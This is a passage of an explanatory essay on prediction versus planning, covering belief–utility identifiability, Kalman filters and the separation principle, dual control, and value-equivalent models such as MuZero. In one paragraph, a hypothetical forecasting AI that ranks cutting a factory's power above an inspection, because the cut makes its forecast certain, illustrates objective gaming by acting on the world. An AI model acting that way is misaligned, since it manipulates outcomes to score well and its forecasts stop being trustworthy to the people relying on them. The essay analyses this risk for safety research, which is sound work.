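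The concern is that a system might plan well but misjudge what the person wants. Suppose the neighbour thinks the commuter hates getting wet, and sets the value of being caught in the rain without an umbrella at −10 instead of 0. On grey mornings, the neighbour's totals are 6 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it. On clear mornings, they are 4.4 for taking it and 8 for leaving it. Both predictions are correct, so watching more grey and clear mornings would never expose the mistake. On a yellow morning, the totals are 5.2 and 4, and the neighbour wrongly predicts that the commuter will take the umbrella. Someone who asked for the prediction in order to follow it would get a competent plan for the wrong goal. A perfectly accurate predictor wouldn't make this error, but one that is only fairly accurate could make it in the situations its training left out.

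Predicting a planner can also be harder than being one. Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a predictor may have to be more intelligent than whoever produced the text. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Anyone who picks 89 and 97 can multiply them to get 8,633, but a system that reads "8,633" must factor it to predict the next number. A system that predicts a writer's mistakes also need not be prone to them itself.

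This supports only part of the claim that a predictor must reproduce the planning. Yudkowsky also thinks it would be surprising if systems trained on this harder task thought the way people do. A predictor may need at least as much ability as the planner and still reach its answer in a different way. Some plans are also easy to predict because the planner has left evidence of them. Anyone who has seen a couple's train tickets can predict where they are going without knowing why they chose that destination.

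### Predicting one's own decisions

A planner may also have to predict its own planning. This came up in December 2025 in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. He had described getting up in the morning by picturing himself getting out of bed and letting that picture act as a command to his muscles. A reader asked whether he had taken this from *active inference*, a theory that the brain produces movements by predicting them.

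Yudkowsky dismissed the theory, writing that prediction and planning "remain incredibly distinct as structures of cognitive work". He granted that human brains use some of their predictive machinery to send control signals, but attributed this to bad design. He compared equations that add the two together to a town sign that gives the sum of the town's elevation, population and founding year.

A commenter, most likely Anna Salamon, partly disagreed. A later reply credits the commenter with a post on "believing in" things, and Salamon published an essay called *Believing In* in 2024. She accepts Yudkowsky's sentence for an agent with a few hypotheses and a few possible actions. But someone deciding what blog post to write can't compare every possible string of characters. The writer has to decide piece by piece, for example whether to write for readers like Alice or readers like Bob, and whether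 to include some idea X. How well the post would suit Alice depends on whether it will contain X, which the writer hasn't decided yet.

Some invented values show what happens:

| | Include X | Leave X out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write for Alice | 10 | 2 |
| Write for Bob | 4 | 6 |

Let p be the author's estimate of the chance that X ends up in the post. Writing for Alice is then worth 2 + 8p and writing for Bob 6 − 2p, so Alice is the better choice if p is above 0.4. If the author puts p at 0.3, writing for Bob is worth 5.4 and writing for Alice 4.4, so the author chooses Bob. A post for Bob is worth 6 without X and 4 with it, so the author then leaves X out. The author predicted that X would probably not go in, and the prediction came true partly because the author relied on it. The resulting post is worth 6, but a post for Alice that included X would have been worth 10.

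An author with only these four options could list them all and pick the best. Twenty yes-or-no decisions give over a million combinations, and a real post involves far more than twenty. Salamon says her own thinking switches between treating a piece as something to decide and treating it as something to predict. She thinks non-human intelligences could plausibly develop the same way. Another participant added that greater intelligence doesn't make it easier to predict one's own decisions, because a more intelligent agent is also harder to predict.

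Yudkowsky and Salamon can both be largely right. Estimating p and comparing 2 + 8p with 6 − 2p are different jobs at every step of the example, which fits the claim that predicting and planning are distinct kinds of work. But the author predicts whether X will go in while choosing a reader, then decides the same question a few minutes later. The estimate also can't be a separable part, because if the author gets better at deciding about X, the true value of p changes and the old estimate becomes wrong. In the commuter's spreadsheet, by contrast, someone can improve the formula that compares the totals without having to update the chance of rain.

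*Agents as webs of beliefs* treats actions as beliefs that come true because the agent holds them. In its example, a runner thinks the chance of winning next month's race is 0.36 with training and 0.04 without. The runner puts the chance of training at 0.25, so the overall chance of winning is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. Active inference would represent the goal as an unrealistically high confidence in winning. If the runner fixes that confidence at 0.28, raising the chance of training to 0.75 makes the beliefs consistent. Because the belief about training is self-fulfilling, the runner then becomes more likely to train.

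But a runner who wants to win and has no reason not to train should train for certain, and 0.75 just follows from the starting numbers. Worse, training cannot raise the chance of winning above 0.36, so if the runner fixes the confidence in winning at 0.5, some other belief has to become false. The essay therefore proposes that goals should only pull beliefs upwards, while evidence holds them in place. Evidence holds the 0.36 and the 0.04 firmly, but not the belief about training, because any value of that belief makes itself true. Even a weak pull can therefore move it almost to 1.

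The proposal puts beliefs, goals and actions into a single web, but it still needs to distinguish the effect of evidence from the effect of the pull. These are close to the predictor's job and the planner's job, so the two roles remain distinct even though the web combines the parts. The essay also lists as an open problem that such an agent might get stuck with mutually consistent beliefs that lead to a poor result, as happens to the author who ends up writing for Bob.

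### Choosing thoughts and choosing states of the world

Suppose a system must forecast tonight whether a factory machine will be running at noon tomorrow. It could improve its expected score by running its simulation for longer, by sending a technician to inspect the machine, or by having the power cut off until the afternoon and forecasting, almost with certainty, that the machine will be idle. When it runs a longer simulation, the system selects only among its own computations, whereas the inspection and the power cut are selections among states of the world. This difference matters for proposals to make AI safe by building a predictor without a planner, because a system could be very good at selecting its computations without ever selecting anything else.

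If a predictor needs experiments and chooses them itself, it also selects among states of the world, because it ranks its possible actions by how accurate they make its forecasts. If cutting the power is one of those actions, the system will rank it above the inspection. To prevent this, someone has to remove the option or score the system on something besides accuracy.

The need to direct attention leads a system only to select among its thoughts, unless it also learns that its choices affect things outside the computation. A predictor has little opportunity to learn this without tools, but a great deal if it sends emails.

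Predicting a planner involves choosing among actions, but only in imagination and according to the planner's goals. A neighbour may work out that a commuter should leave the umbrella at home, but that conclusion alone has no effect on the commuter. If a person or program carries out the predicted plan, the planning behind the prediction does affect the world, and so does any mistake about the goal.

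## Can behaviour show where an agent's beliefs end and its goals begin?

The neighbour who misjudged how much the commuter hates getting wet at least knew the chance of rain. Often an observer knows neither what an agent believes nor what it wants, and has to infer both from what it does. Suppose two observers, Ruth and Omar, watch the commuter take the umbrella on grey mornings and leave it at home on clear ones. Ruth explains this with the original table of utilities and a belief that rain follows half of all grey mornings. Omar thinks the commuter expects rain on 80 percent of them. To keep the choices the same, he divides the two rain utilities by 1.6 and multiplies the two dry ones by 2.5:

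| | Rain | Dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 10 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 25 |

In Omar's account, taking the umbrella on a grey morning is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, and leaving it is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 5. Ruth's totals are also 6 and 5.

The commuter's choices on clear mornings don't show whether Ruth's or Omar's account is right. Ruth puts the chance of rain at one in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. Omar multiplies the odds by four, as he did for grey mornings, and gets 4 to 9, or a chance of about 0.31. His totals are 8.5 for taking the umbrella and 17.3 for leaving it, while Ruth's are 4.4 and 9. Both of his totals are about 1.9 times hers, so on both accounts the commuter leaves the umbrella at home. Multiplying Ruth's odds by four also preserves the choice under a yellow sky or any other.

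Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof of the general rule. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, and u(x) the utility of outcome x. Choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and multiply every utility in state s by p(s)/q(s). Then

q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x) = p(s) × u(x),

so every option keeps its expected utility. An observer can therefore change the probabilities however he likes, provided he rescales the utilities in each state the opposite way.

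Ruth could object that rain follows only half of grey mornings. That shows what the commuter ought to believe, but the commuter may be mistaken, so nobody can tell from these choices alone whether they reflect a false belief or an unusual preference.

### What the representation theorems deliver

According to a *representation theorem*, anyone whose choices obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about choices between lotteries with known odds, such as a 30 percent chance of a holiday. If the choices obey the axioms, they determine the person's utilities, apart from the zero point and the unit. The choices reveal nothing about the person's beliefs, because the odds are part of the description of each lottery.

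Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both beliefs and utilities from choices. Each option specifies what the person gets in each state of the world, but not how likely each state is. According to *Context-dependent Utilities*, preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms determine a unique probability for every event and a utility function that is unique up to a linear transformation. The basic idea is to infer beliefs from bets. Someone who would rather have £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely.

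But this only follows if £10 is worth as much to them in the rain as in the dry. Savage's axioms require people to rank outcomes the same way in every state, so someone who prefers £10 to £5 in dry weather must also prefer it in the rain, but the difference can matter more to them in one than in the other. Multiplying all the rain utilities by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, and if the probabilities are rescaled to compensate, the new beliefs and utilities fit the axioms as well as the originals. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we also assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this assumption a convention that the axioms don't imply and that has no consequences for choice.

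Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) used two currencies to illustrate the problem. Suppose a trader is indifferent between 100 dollars if a central bank devalues the pound and 100 dollars if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. If a pound will buy one dollar after a devaluation and two dollars otherwise, she is also indifferent between 200 pounds if the bank devalues and 100 pounds if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a pound, rather than a dollar, is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she puts the chance of devaluation at one third. The observer's choice of currency changes the belief attributed to her, although her choices are the same.

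The problem also arises in ordinary insurance. Someone who buys little cover against a serious illness may think the illness is unlikely, or may think money would be of little use to them once they were ill. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, therefore let utility depend on events and accept that many sets of probabilities will fit the person's choices. They then use an argument from economic theory to pick one set as the person's beliefs.

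### Choosing the weather

Ruth and Omar can make progress on their disagreement if the commuter has some influence over the weather they travel in. Suppose the commuter has to travel once this week, with the umbrella, and can choose between a grey day and a clear one. On Ruth's account, the grey day is worth 6 and the clear day 4.4, because carrying an umbrella for nothing is a nuisance. On Omar's, the grey day is worth 6 and the clear day 8.5. If the commuter travels on the grey day, Omar is wrong. He can't fix this by changing the probabilities. Anyone who takes the umbrella only on grey mornings must think those are the wetter ones, and in his table someone with an umbrella prefers dry weather, so the commuter would still choose the clear day.

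Baccelli proves a general version of this result, in which an agent's choices can determine its beliefs completely if its influence is rich enough. With two states, for example, the agent must be able to bring about at least two different sets of probabilities. The proof also assumes that exerting this influence reduces the agent's utility by the same amount whichever way the agent does it, and that an outcome's utility in a given state doesn't depend on which option the agent chose. Without this last assumption, an observer can rescale beliefs and utilities separately for each option, so the choices no longer determine the beliefs.

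Baccelli shows that choices can reveal the beliefs of some agents that have no influence over what happens, which economists had thought impossible. These agents don't maximise expected utility. One such agent considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that gives it the worst expected result. The choices of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser still can't reveal its beliefs if it has no influence. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, agents choose both an action, which influences what happens, and a bet on the result. A bet that leaves the agent equally well off whatever happens produces a recognisable pattern of choices, from which an observer can work out the agent's probabilities.

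### When nobody knows how well the agent chooses

Ruth and Omar both assume that the commuter picks the option with the higher expected utility, but real people have biases and make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a "planner" that turns any reward function into a policy. This planner includes the person's false beliefs, so it covers the roles of both predictor and planner, and *decision procedure* is a less confusing name for it.

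The observer in their proof already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every state, so further watching can't help. Even so, at least three combinations of reward and procedure always fit. For the note on the commuter's door, they are:

- a reward of 1 for doing what the note recommends and 0 for anything else, with a procedure that picks the action with the highest immediate reward;
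- a reward of −1 for doing what the note recommends and 0 for anything else, with a procedure that picks the lowest;
- a reward of 0 for everything, with a procedure that follows the note regardless of reward.

Reversing the signs in a sensible account of the behaviour gives another account that fits. Put a minus sign in front of every utility in Ruth's table, and suppose the commuter always picks the option with the lowest total. On a grey morning the totals are −6 for taking the umbrella and −5 for leaving it, so the commuter takes it. On this account, the commuter would much rather be out in the rain without an umbrella than with one, and reliably makes the worst choice. Any reward function can fit the behaviour when paired with a suitable decision procedure, because there is always a procedure that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy.

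Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, if it has no knowledge of the reward function of the person it is helping, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest possible regret. Regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best result. For example, an assistant might have to serve tea or coffee to someone for whom the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If it always serves tea, its regret may be 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, its regret is 1 on average, whichever drink the person wants, and it can't guarantee anything better.

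Preferring the simplest combination doesn't identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given combination. Running the procedure on the reward gives the policy and takes only a few extra instructions, so no combination that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three odd combinations is the policy with a few instructions added, so they are all about as simple as possible. Changing both signs also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't reliably separate a sensible reward function from its opposite. Adding running time to the measure doesn't help.

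The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which a single character stands for the true combination. Combinations that are "about as simple" can still differ by a few bits. A difference of only ten bits gives the simpler one starting odds of about a thousand to one, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the true combination is the simpler one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true combination is much more complex than the odd ones. One of their reasons is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of someone's decision procedure would have to include such facts. Even if the conjecture is false, the odd combinations would still be roughly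 as complex as the true one.

### Alice's call

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker game in which beliefs and goals change together. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding.

A poker player who calls Bob's bet may want to win money and think the odds are in her favour. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens that would beat her. In this hand, the two goals are opposites, and so are the two beliefs about who will win. Both combinations lead her to call, so the call alone doesn't show which one she has.

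Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer who could read Alice's algorithm might be able to tell her beliefs from her goals. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the algorithm helps only if the observer is right about what its variables stand for.

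One could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. If she folds a hand that she knows is the best, she probably isn't playing for money. People usually judge each other this way, but the method assumes that Alice acts sensibly on what she knows.

### Assumptions about how people choose

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

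Researchers who infer preferences from data build in such assumptions explicitly. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that do this, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both often use the formula

P(option) = exp(Q(option)/σ) / Σ exp(Q/σ),

where Q is the value of an option, the sum runs over all the options, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. With σ = 1, a commuter who values taking the umbrella at 6 and leaving it at 5 takes it on 73 percent of grey mornings.

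Mistakes then provide evidence about the commuter's beliefs and goals. Ruth's account predicts that the commuter wrongly takes the umbrella on about one clear morning in a hundred, while Omar's predicts about one in 7,000. A long enough record could distinguish these two accounts, but Omar can revise his to predict the same mistakes as Ruth's. He keeps his table and raises the commuter's expected chance of rain on clear mornings from 0.31 to 0.52. His totals become 7.4 and 12, which differ by 4.6, as Ruth's do. Under the formula, behaviour rules out many combinations of beliefs and goals but doesn't show which of the rest is true.

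Such assumptions can still be useful. Rawat and Rust report that one project used data from 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the results improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. This is good evidence that the estimates help to recommend routes, but weaker evidence that they separate preferences from beliefs, since some travellers may take a slow road because they haven't heard about a faster one.

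Recent systems that infer beliefs and goals together make similar assumptions. *AutoToM* (2025) prompts a language model to estimate how likely an action is, given a person's goal and belief. The prompt states that actions that don't fit the belief are very unlikely, unless the person's goal is to hinder others. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a network to infer an agent's desires, beliefs and current goal from its movements. In training, a simulator supplies the right answers for all three, and the agents take roughly the shortest path to their goals. The paper states that its accuracy tests rely on these known answers, and it doesn't claim that behaviour alone would be enough.

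### Watching in more than one setting

An observer who knows that an agent chooses optimally can resolve much of the uncertainty about its reward function by watching it in many environments. Varied observations can also resolve uncertainty about some social preferences. For example, someone who gives up a good seat may care about the other person or may not value the seat. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that such ambiguity persists unless an observer sees the agents in several different groups.

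Observing an agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann pose, because their observer already knows what the agent would do in every state. The extra observations help only when combined with an assumption about how well the agent chooses.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can learn about what an AI will do in a new environment, given strong assumptions of this kind. For their main results, they assume that the AI maximises expected utility, that the observer knows that utility, and that the AI's beliefs about the effects of its actions are accurate in the environment where it trained.

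Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects patients' blood pressure and recovery. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both match all the training data. For the new patients, one model gives success rates of 20 percent for A and 80 percent for B, while the other gives 80 percent for A and 40 percent for B. The observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though the observer knows its goal and its beliefs about the original patients are perfectly accurate.

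The training data narrow the possibilities. From the AI's point of view, B's success rate minus A's could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. This range narrows if the AI also has accurate beliefs in further environments. It widens if the AI has learned its own idea of health instead of the intended one, to between −0.64 and 0.82 in an example where the two usually agree. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's real goal relates to the intended one, the range is −1 to 1, and the observer can infer nothing about the AI's choice from the training data.

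### Two corners of a triangle

Richens and colleagues describe a relationship between an agent's world model, goal and policy in which an observer who knows any two can infer a good deal about the third. The commuter's note illustrates how much an observer can infer from each pair.

Suppose Ruth knows the probabilities of rain, 0.5 on grey mornings and 0.1 on clear ones, and the commuter chooses well. The commuter takes the umbrella on grey mornings, so its benefit in the rain must be greater than its cost in the dry, and leaves it on clear ones, so the benefit must be less than nine times the cost. The original table's benefit of 8 and cost of 6 fit, but so would many other values. If Ruth knows the utilities instead, she can only tell whether each of the commuter's estimates of the chance of rain is above or below the break-even point of 3/7. If she knows both, she can write the note herself.

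From the note alone, she can't even tell whether the commuter dislikes getting wet. A commuter would follow the same note if they enjoyed getting wet, believed that rain comes from clear skies, and found an umbrella useful as a walking stick in dry weather.

The theorem that recovers a world model from a general agent avoids the problem of telling beliefs from goals because the experimenter supplies the goals and the agent has to be competent at them. If the delivery robot had come to like pushing the door for its own sake, and so switched to pushing too early, that preference would look like a belief that the door sticks. A low enough failure rate at the supplied goals rules this out.

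*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the same reasoning to people who rate an AI's behaviour. A person who sees only part of what a cleaning robot does may give it a low score because they dislike the result, or because they wrongly believe it broke something out of sight. The paper examines how much the scores reveal about what the person wants, given a model of what the person believes.

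### Two spreadsheets

All these methods look for a division into beliefs and goals that explains an agent's behaviour. Even if only one division fits, it may describe the agent's choices without corresponding to anything separate inside it. Bellot and colleagues say that their world models represent an AI's decision-making and are not claims about its actual cognitive architecture. Even if Ruth proved that her account was the only one that fitted, the note on the door would still have no separate places for beliefs and utilities.

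Conversely, two agents can have separate parts and still make the same choices. Suppose Ruth and Omar each build a spreadsheet from their own account of the commuter, and their recommendations match under every kind of sky. Someone then changes the chance of rain on grey mornings to 0.6 in both spreadsheets. Ruth's totals become 6.4 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it, so her spreadsheet still recommends taking it. Omar's become 7 and 10, so his recommends leaving it.

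## When can a predictor be built without knowing the goal or the plan?

Ruth's and Omar's spreadsheets keep probabilities and utilities in separate columns, so either of them could leave the chance of rain to a meteorologist who knows nothing about the commuter. Engineers often want the same division of labour, with one team building the predictor and another building the planner, and neither needing to know what the other is doing. Control theorists, who study how to steer machines and processes, have identified a class of systems for which this division does not make the result worse. They can also explain why it fails for many others.

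### An autopilot with two gains

Suppose an autopilot has to keep a boat on a straight line between two buoys. Let x be the boat's distance in metres to the right of the line. Once a minute the autopilot steers by some amount u, the waves add a random push, and the boat's new position is

x′ = x + u + push.

The autopilot measures x with a satellite receiver, whose reading is x plus a random error. The push and the error both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance 1. Each minute adds a penalty of x² + ru², where r is the weight on steering, and the autopilot's goal is to keep the average penalty as low as possible. For now, r = 1.

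A *Kalman filter*, the standard estimator for such systems, acts as the predictor. It calculates where the last correction should have put the boat, then moves that figure towards the new reading by a fraction of the difference, called the *Kalman gain*. A controller acts as the planner. It multiplies the estimate by a *control gain* and steers the boat that far back towards the line. Here both gains are 0.618. If the filter predicts that the boat is at 2 metres and the reading is 3, the new estimate is 2 + 0.618 × 1 = 2.618, and the autopilot steers 0.618 × 2.618 = 1.618 metres to the left.

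The Kalman gain is S/(S + R), where S is the variance of the expected position just before a reading and R is the variance of the receiver's error. A reading cuts the variance to SR/(S + R), and the waves then add 1, so the variance settles where S = SR/(S + R) + 1, which simplifies to S² = S + R. The control gain is P/(P + r), where Px² is the total penalty, now and later, for being x metres off the line. Choosing the correction that minimizes the total penalty at each step gives P² = P + r. With R = r = 1, S and P are both 1.618.

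The two equations have no quantity in common, so a change in one job leaves the other alone:

| | Control gain | Kalman gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original boat | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Steering costs ten times as much (r = 10) | 0.270 | 0.618 |
| Receiver's error variance is ten times as large (R = 10) | 0.618 | 0.270 |

The reason is that steering moves the boat without changing how well the autopilot can locate it. After a correction u, the expected squared distance from the line is (estimate + u)² plus the variance of the estimate, plus 1 for the waves. The filter has to receive the correction, but not the reason for it, to allow for its effect exactly. The variance is then the same whichever way the boat goes, so the controller can ignore it and treat the estimate as the boat's true position, a property called *certainty equivalence*. According to the *separation principle*, for a system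 like this with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, engineers can build the best possible autopilot by designing the best filter and the best controller independently and joining them together.

Without quadratic costs, the planner usually needs more than a best guess. Suppose the commuter faces a 45 percent chance of rain. The best guess is that it will stay dry, which favours leaving the umbrella at home, but taking it has the higher expected value (5.8 against 5.5). The commuter therefore needs the probability of rain, which the meteorologist can still supply without knowing the utilities. The same is true much more generally. Zhu sets out the general form of the filter, which doesn't use the goal and applies Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state from a model of how the world changes and a model of the sensors.

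Someone with a correct model of the world and its sensors can therefore write the updating rule whatever the goal is. But the rule needs evidence, and the planner's actions often determine which evidence arrives.

### Actions that buy information

A visitor to a small town can have lunch at one of two cafés. Lunch at the old café is always worth 5. Lunch at the new café is worth 10 every day if the café is good and 0 every day if it is bad. The visitor thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it is good, and one lunch there will show whether it is. Researchers call this kind of problem a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine.

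If the visitor stays for one day, the new café is worth 4 and the old one 5, so the visitor should choose the old one. If the visitor stays for two days, trying the new café first is worth 0.4 × (10 + 10) + 0.6 × (0 + 5) = 11, compared with 10 for two lunches at the old one. For a stay of n days, the new café is worth trying if the chance that it is good exceeds 1/(n + 1), so a visitor who stays for ten days should try it even if there is only a one in ten chance that it is good.

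A planner given only the estimate of 4 would pick the old café every day, so the estimate would never change. To choose well, it also needs a forecast of what the predictor would forecast later under each plan it might follow. For example, one lunch at the new café would replace the 0.4 with either 1 or 0.

The goal also affects what the visitor ends up believing. If a good lunch at the new café were worth 6 to the visitor instead of 10, trying it on a two-day stay would be worth only 7.8. This visitor should stick to the old café, and will leave town still believing the new one has a 0.4 chance of being good. Both visitors can use the same rule for updating their beliefs, but they finish with different beliefs because their goals lead them to different cafés.

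Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum observed that the controller of an uncertain process has to both steer and probe it, which he called *dual control*. *A Control Theory inspired Exploration Method for a Linear Bandit* (2025) proves that separation fails for bandits whose payoffs depend on a hidden state with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, because the chosen option directly affects the estimate.

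A small change to the boat has the same effect. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) takes the same linear system but lets the variance of the sensor error grow with distance x from the line, as 1 + x². Suppose the autopilot's estimate is 0 with a variance of 1, and it can either stay on the line or move 2 metres away. Either way, the variance just before the next reading is 2. On the line, the Kalman gain is 2/3 and the reading cuts the variance to 0.67. Two metres away, the gain is 2/7 and the reading cuts it only to 1.43. The reading on the line carries about three times as much information, so the autopilot now has a reason to stay there besides the penalty for being off the line.

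If the error variance were constant, both readings would give the same information. For this reason, active inference agents, whose objective includes a reward for learning, have no incentive to explore in ordinary linear systems with Gaussian noise. Corva builds on an earlier proof of this result.

In the 1970s Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse called an action's influence on later uncertainty its *dual effect*. Their theorem states that, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds if and only if actions have no such effect on the variance of the estimate. As Corva recounts, Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof of the "only if" half, and a counterexample in which it is optimal to treat the estimate as true even though actions change the uncertainty. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) explains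 that this can happen when the expected future cost doesn't depend on the information an action produces. For example, on the visitor's last day in town, lunch at the new café would still be informative, but the visitor has no later lunch to use the information on.

When information does matter, a separated design can do very badly. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) examines linear systems in which the control inputs also affect what the sensors pick up. In one example, an input improves the sensor readings but adds to the control cost and doesn't move the system. A controller built on the separation principle never uses this input, and ends up following a sequence of actions fixed in advance. The paper proves that such a controller can even be a local maximum of the cost, so no small change could make it worse. In experiments with the same kind of system, *Dual Control of Linear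 Systems from Bilinear Observations* (2026) obtained better results from a controller that plans over both the estimate and its uncertainty. Its actions differed most from those of the separated controller when uncertainty was high.

### When the system itself is uncertain

So far the autopilot has known how the boat responds to steering. Now suppose the boat has a new rudder, and steering by u moves it by b × u, where b is uncertain. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) uses a system of this kind to compare ways of handling the uncertainty.

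Suppose a boat is 1 metre off the line and r = 1. The autopilot's estimate of b has a mean of 1 and a variance of 98, so the rudder could easily be ten times as strong as expected or work in reverse. A certainty-equivalent controller that looks one step ahead treats b as exactly 1 and steers by 0.5. If b is actually 11, this moves the boat 5.5 metres, which puts it 4.5 metres past the line. A cautious controller minimises the expected loss over the next step, taking the variance into account, and steers by 1/(1 + 98 + 1) = 0.01.

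The cautious controller avoids the overshoot but learns almost nothing. In Klenske and Hennig's formula, with waves of variance 1, the variance of b after a correction u is 98/(98u² + 1). Steering by 0.01 reduces it only to about 97, while steering by 0.5 reduces it to about 3.8. The certainty-equivalent controller learns much more, but only by accident. As uncertainty rises, the cautious controller acts less, and in the extreme case it neither acts nor learns, which control theorists call the turn-off phenomenon.

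Klenske and Hennig point out that the cautious rule is optimal for the final step of any plan, since nothing comes after it. With two steps left, the first correction can improve the second. They could not calculate the expected loss of a first correction exactly, even for this one-variable system, so they estimated it by random sampling. In their example, the best first correction was a push to one side or the other, and doing nothing was worse.

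The best time to probe also depends on the plan. In a simulation from *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), an optimal controller does nothing for three steps because exploration isn't yet worthwhile, so it learns nothing about how the system responds to its inputs. It then randomises its input for one step and quickly learns how the system responds.

Separation can also fail when two controllers don't share what they know. If two people take turns steering the boat and can't speak to each other, the first may steer partly to signal to the second where the boat is. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen constructed a two-controller problem in which some non-linear rules outperform every linear one, even though the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic. Corva distinguishes this from the dual effect, which can arise even for a single agent with perfect memory.

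### Models that keep only what the planner needs

An updating rule that covers every hidden state of a complicated world takes more memory than any real system has, so its designers have to leave things out. What they can safely leave out depends on the goal. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should use it for a model that is directly useful for planning.

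The definition uses the *Bellman update*, a basic step in calculating how good a policy is. Take a policy and a function v that assigns a value to each state. The update for a state s is the expected immediate reward for acting once according to the policy, plus the average of v over the states that could come next:

expected reward + Σ P(next state | s, policy) × v(next state).

(Many versions also multiply the sum by a discount factor.) Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

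Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, and it doesn't matter whether the parcel goes to the red desk or the blue one. The robot can take either of two corridors, with these results:

| | Red desk | Blue desk | Locked door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left corridor | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Right corridor | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If reaching either desk is worth 10 and the locked door is worth 0, the left corridor is worth 8 and the right one 6. A simpler model could merge the two desks into a single state, reached with probability 0.8 from the left corridor and 0.6 from the right. For this goal, the simpler model is value equivalent to the full table and takes less memory. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that older methods for learning models don't account for how the agent will use the model, and so may use capacity on irrelevant details.

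Now suppose only the blue desk accepts parcels. In the full table, the left corridor is worth 3 and the right one 5, so the robot should switch to the right. The simpler model has no separate state for the blue desk. If an engineer assigns the new value to the merged state, the planner still sends the robot left. Changing the goal alone can't fix this, because the old goal determined which differences the predictor kept.

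Grimm argues that value equivalence underlies the success of several systems, including MuZero. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play chess, Go, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. It turns the current position into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a neural network calculates how each possible move would change them. A search through these imagined moves then selects one. Training teaches the network to predict rewards, the eventual result and the moves the search selects. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

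MuZero's predictor depends on the goal, even though its designers can point to the network that predicts and the search that plans. Suppose someone wants it to win at chess while keeping both bishops. A program with an explicit board could keep its rules and change only its scoring function. MuZero's hidden state might not record where the bishops are in an imagined position that is already won, because its training didn't reward doing so. It might still record their positions, because value equivalence allows a model to drop information but doesn't require it to. So we have to test whether a particular network can handle a new goal.

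A model can leave out less when it has to serve more goals. If v is 1 for the blue desk and 0 everywhere else, and there are no immediate rewards, the Bellman update for an action is the probability that the action leads to the blue desk. A model that gives correct updates for every such function and every action must therefore have every transition probability right. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also depends on a wide range of goals.

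A value-equivalent model depends on the agent's behaviour as well as its goal, because it is defined for a particular set of policies. If no policy in the set takes the right-hand corridor, the model can contain any numbers for that corridor.

### Three things a predictor can predict

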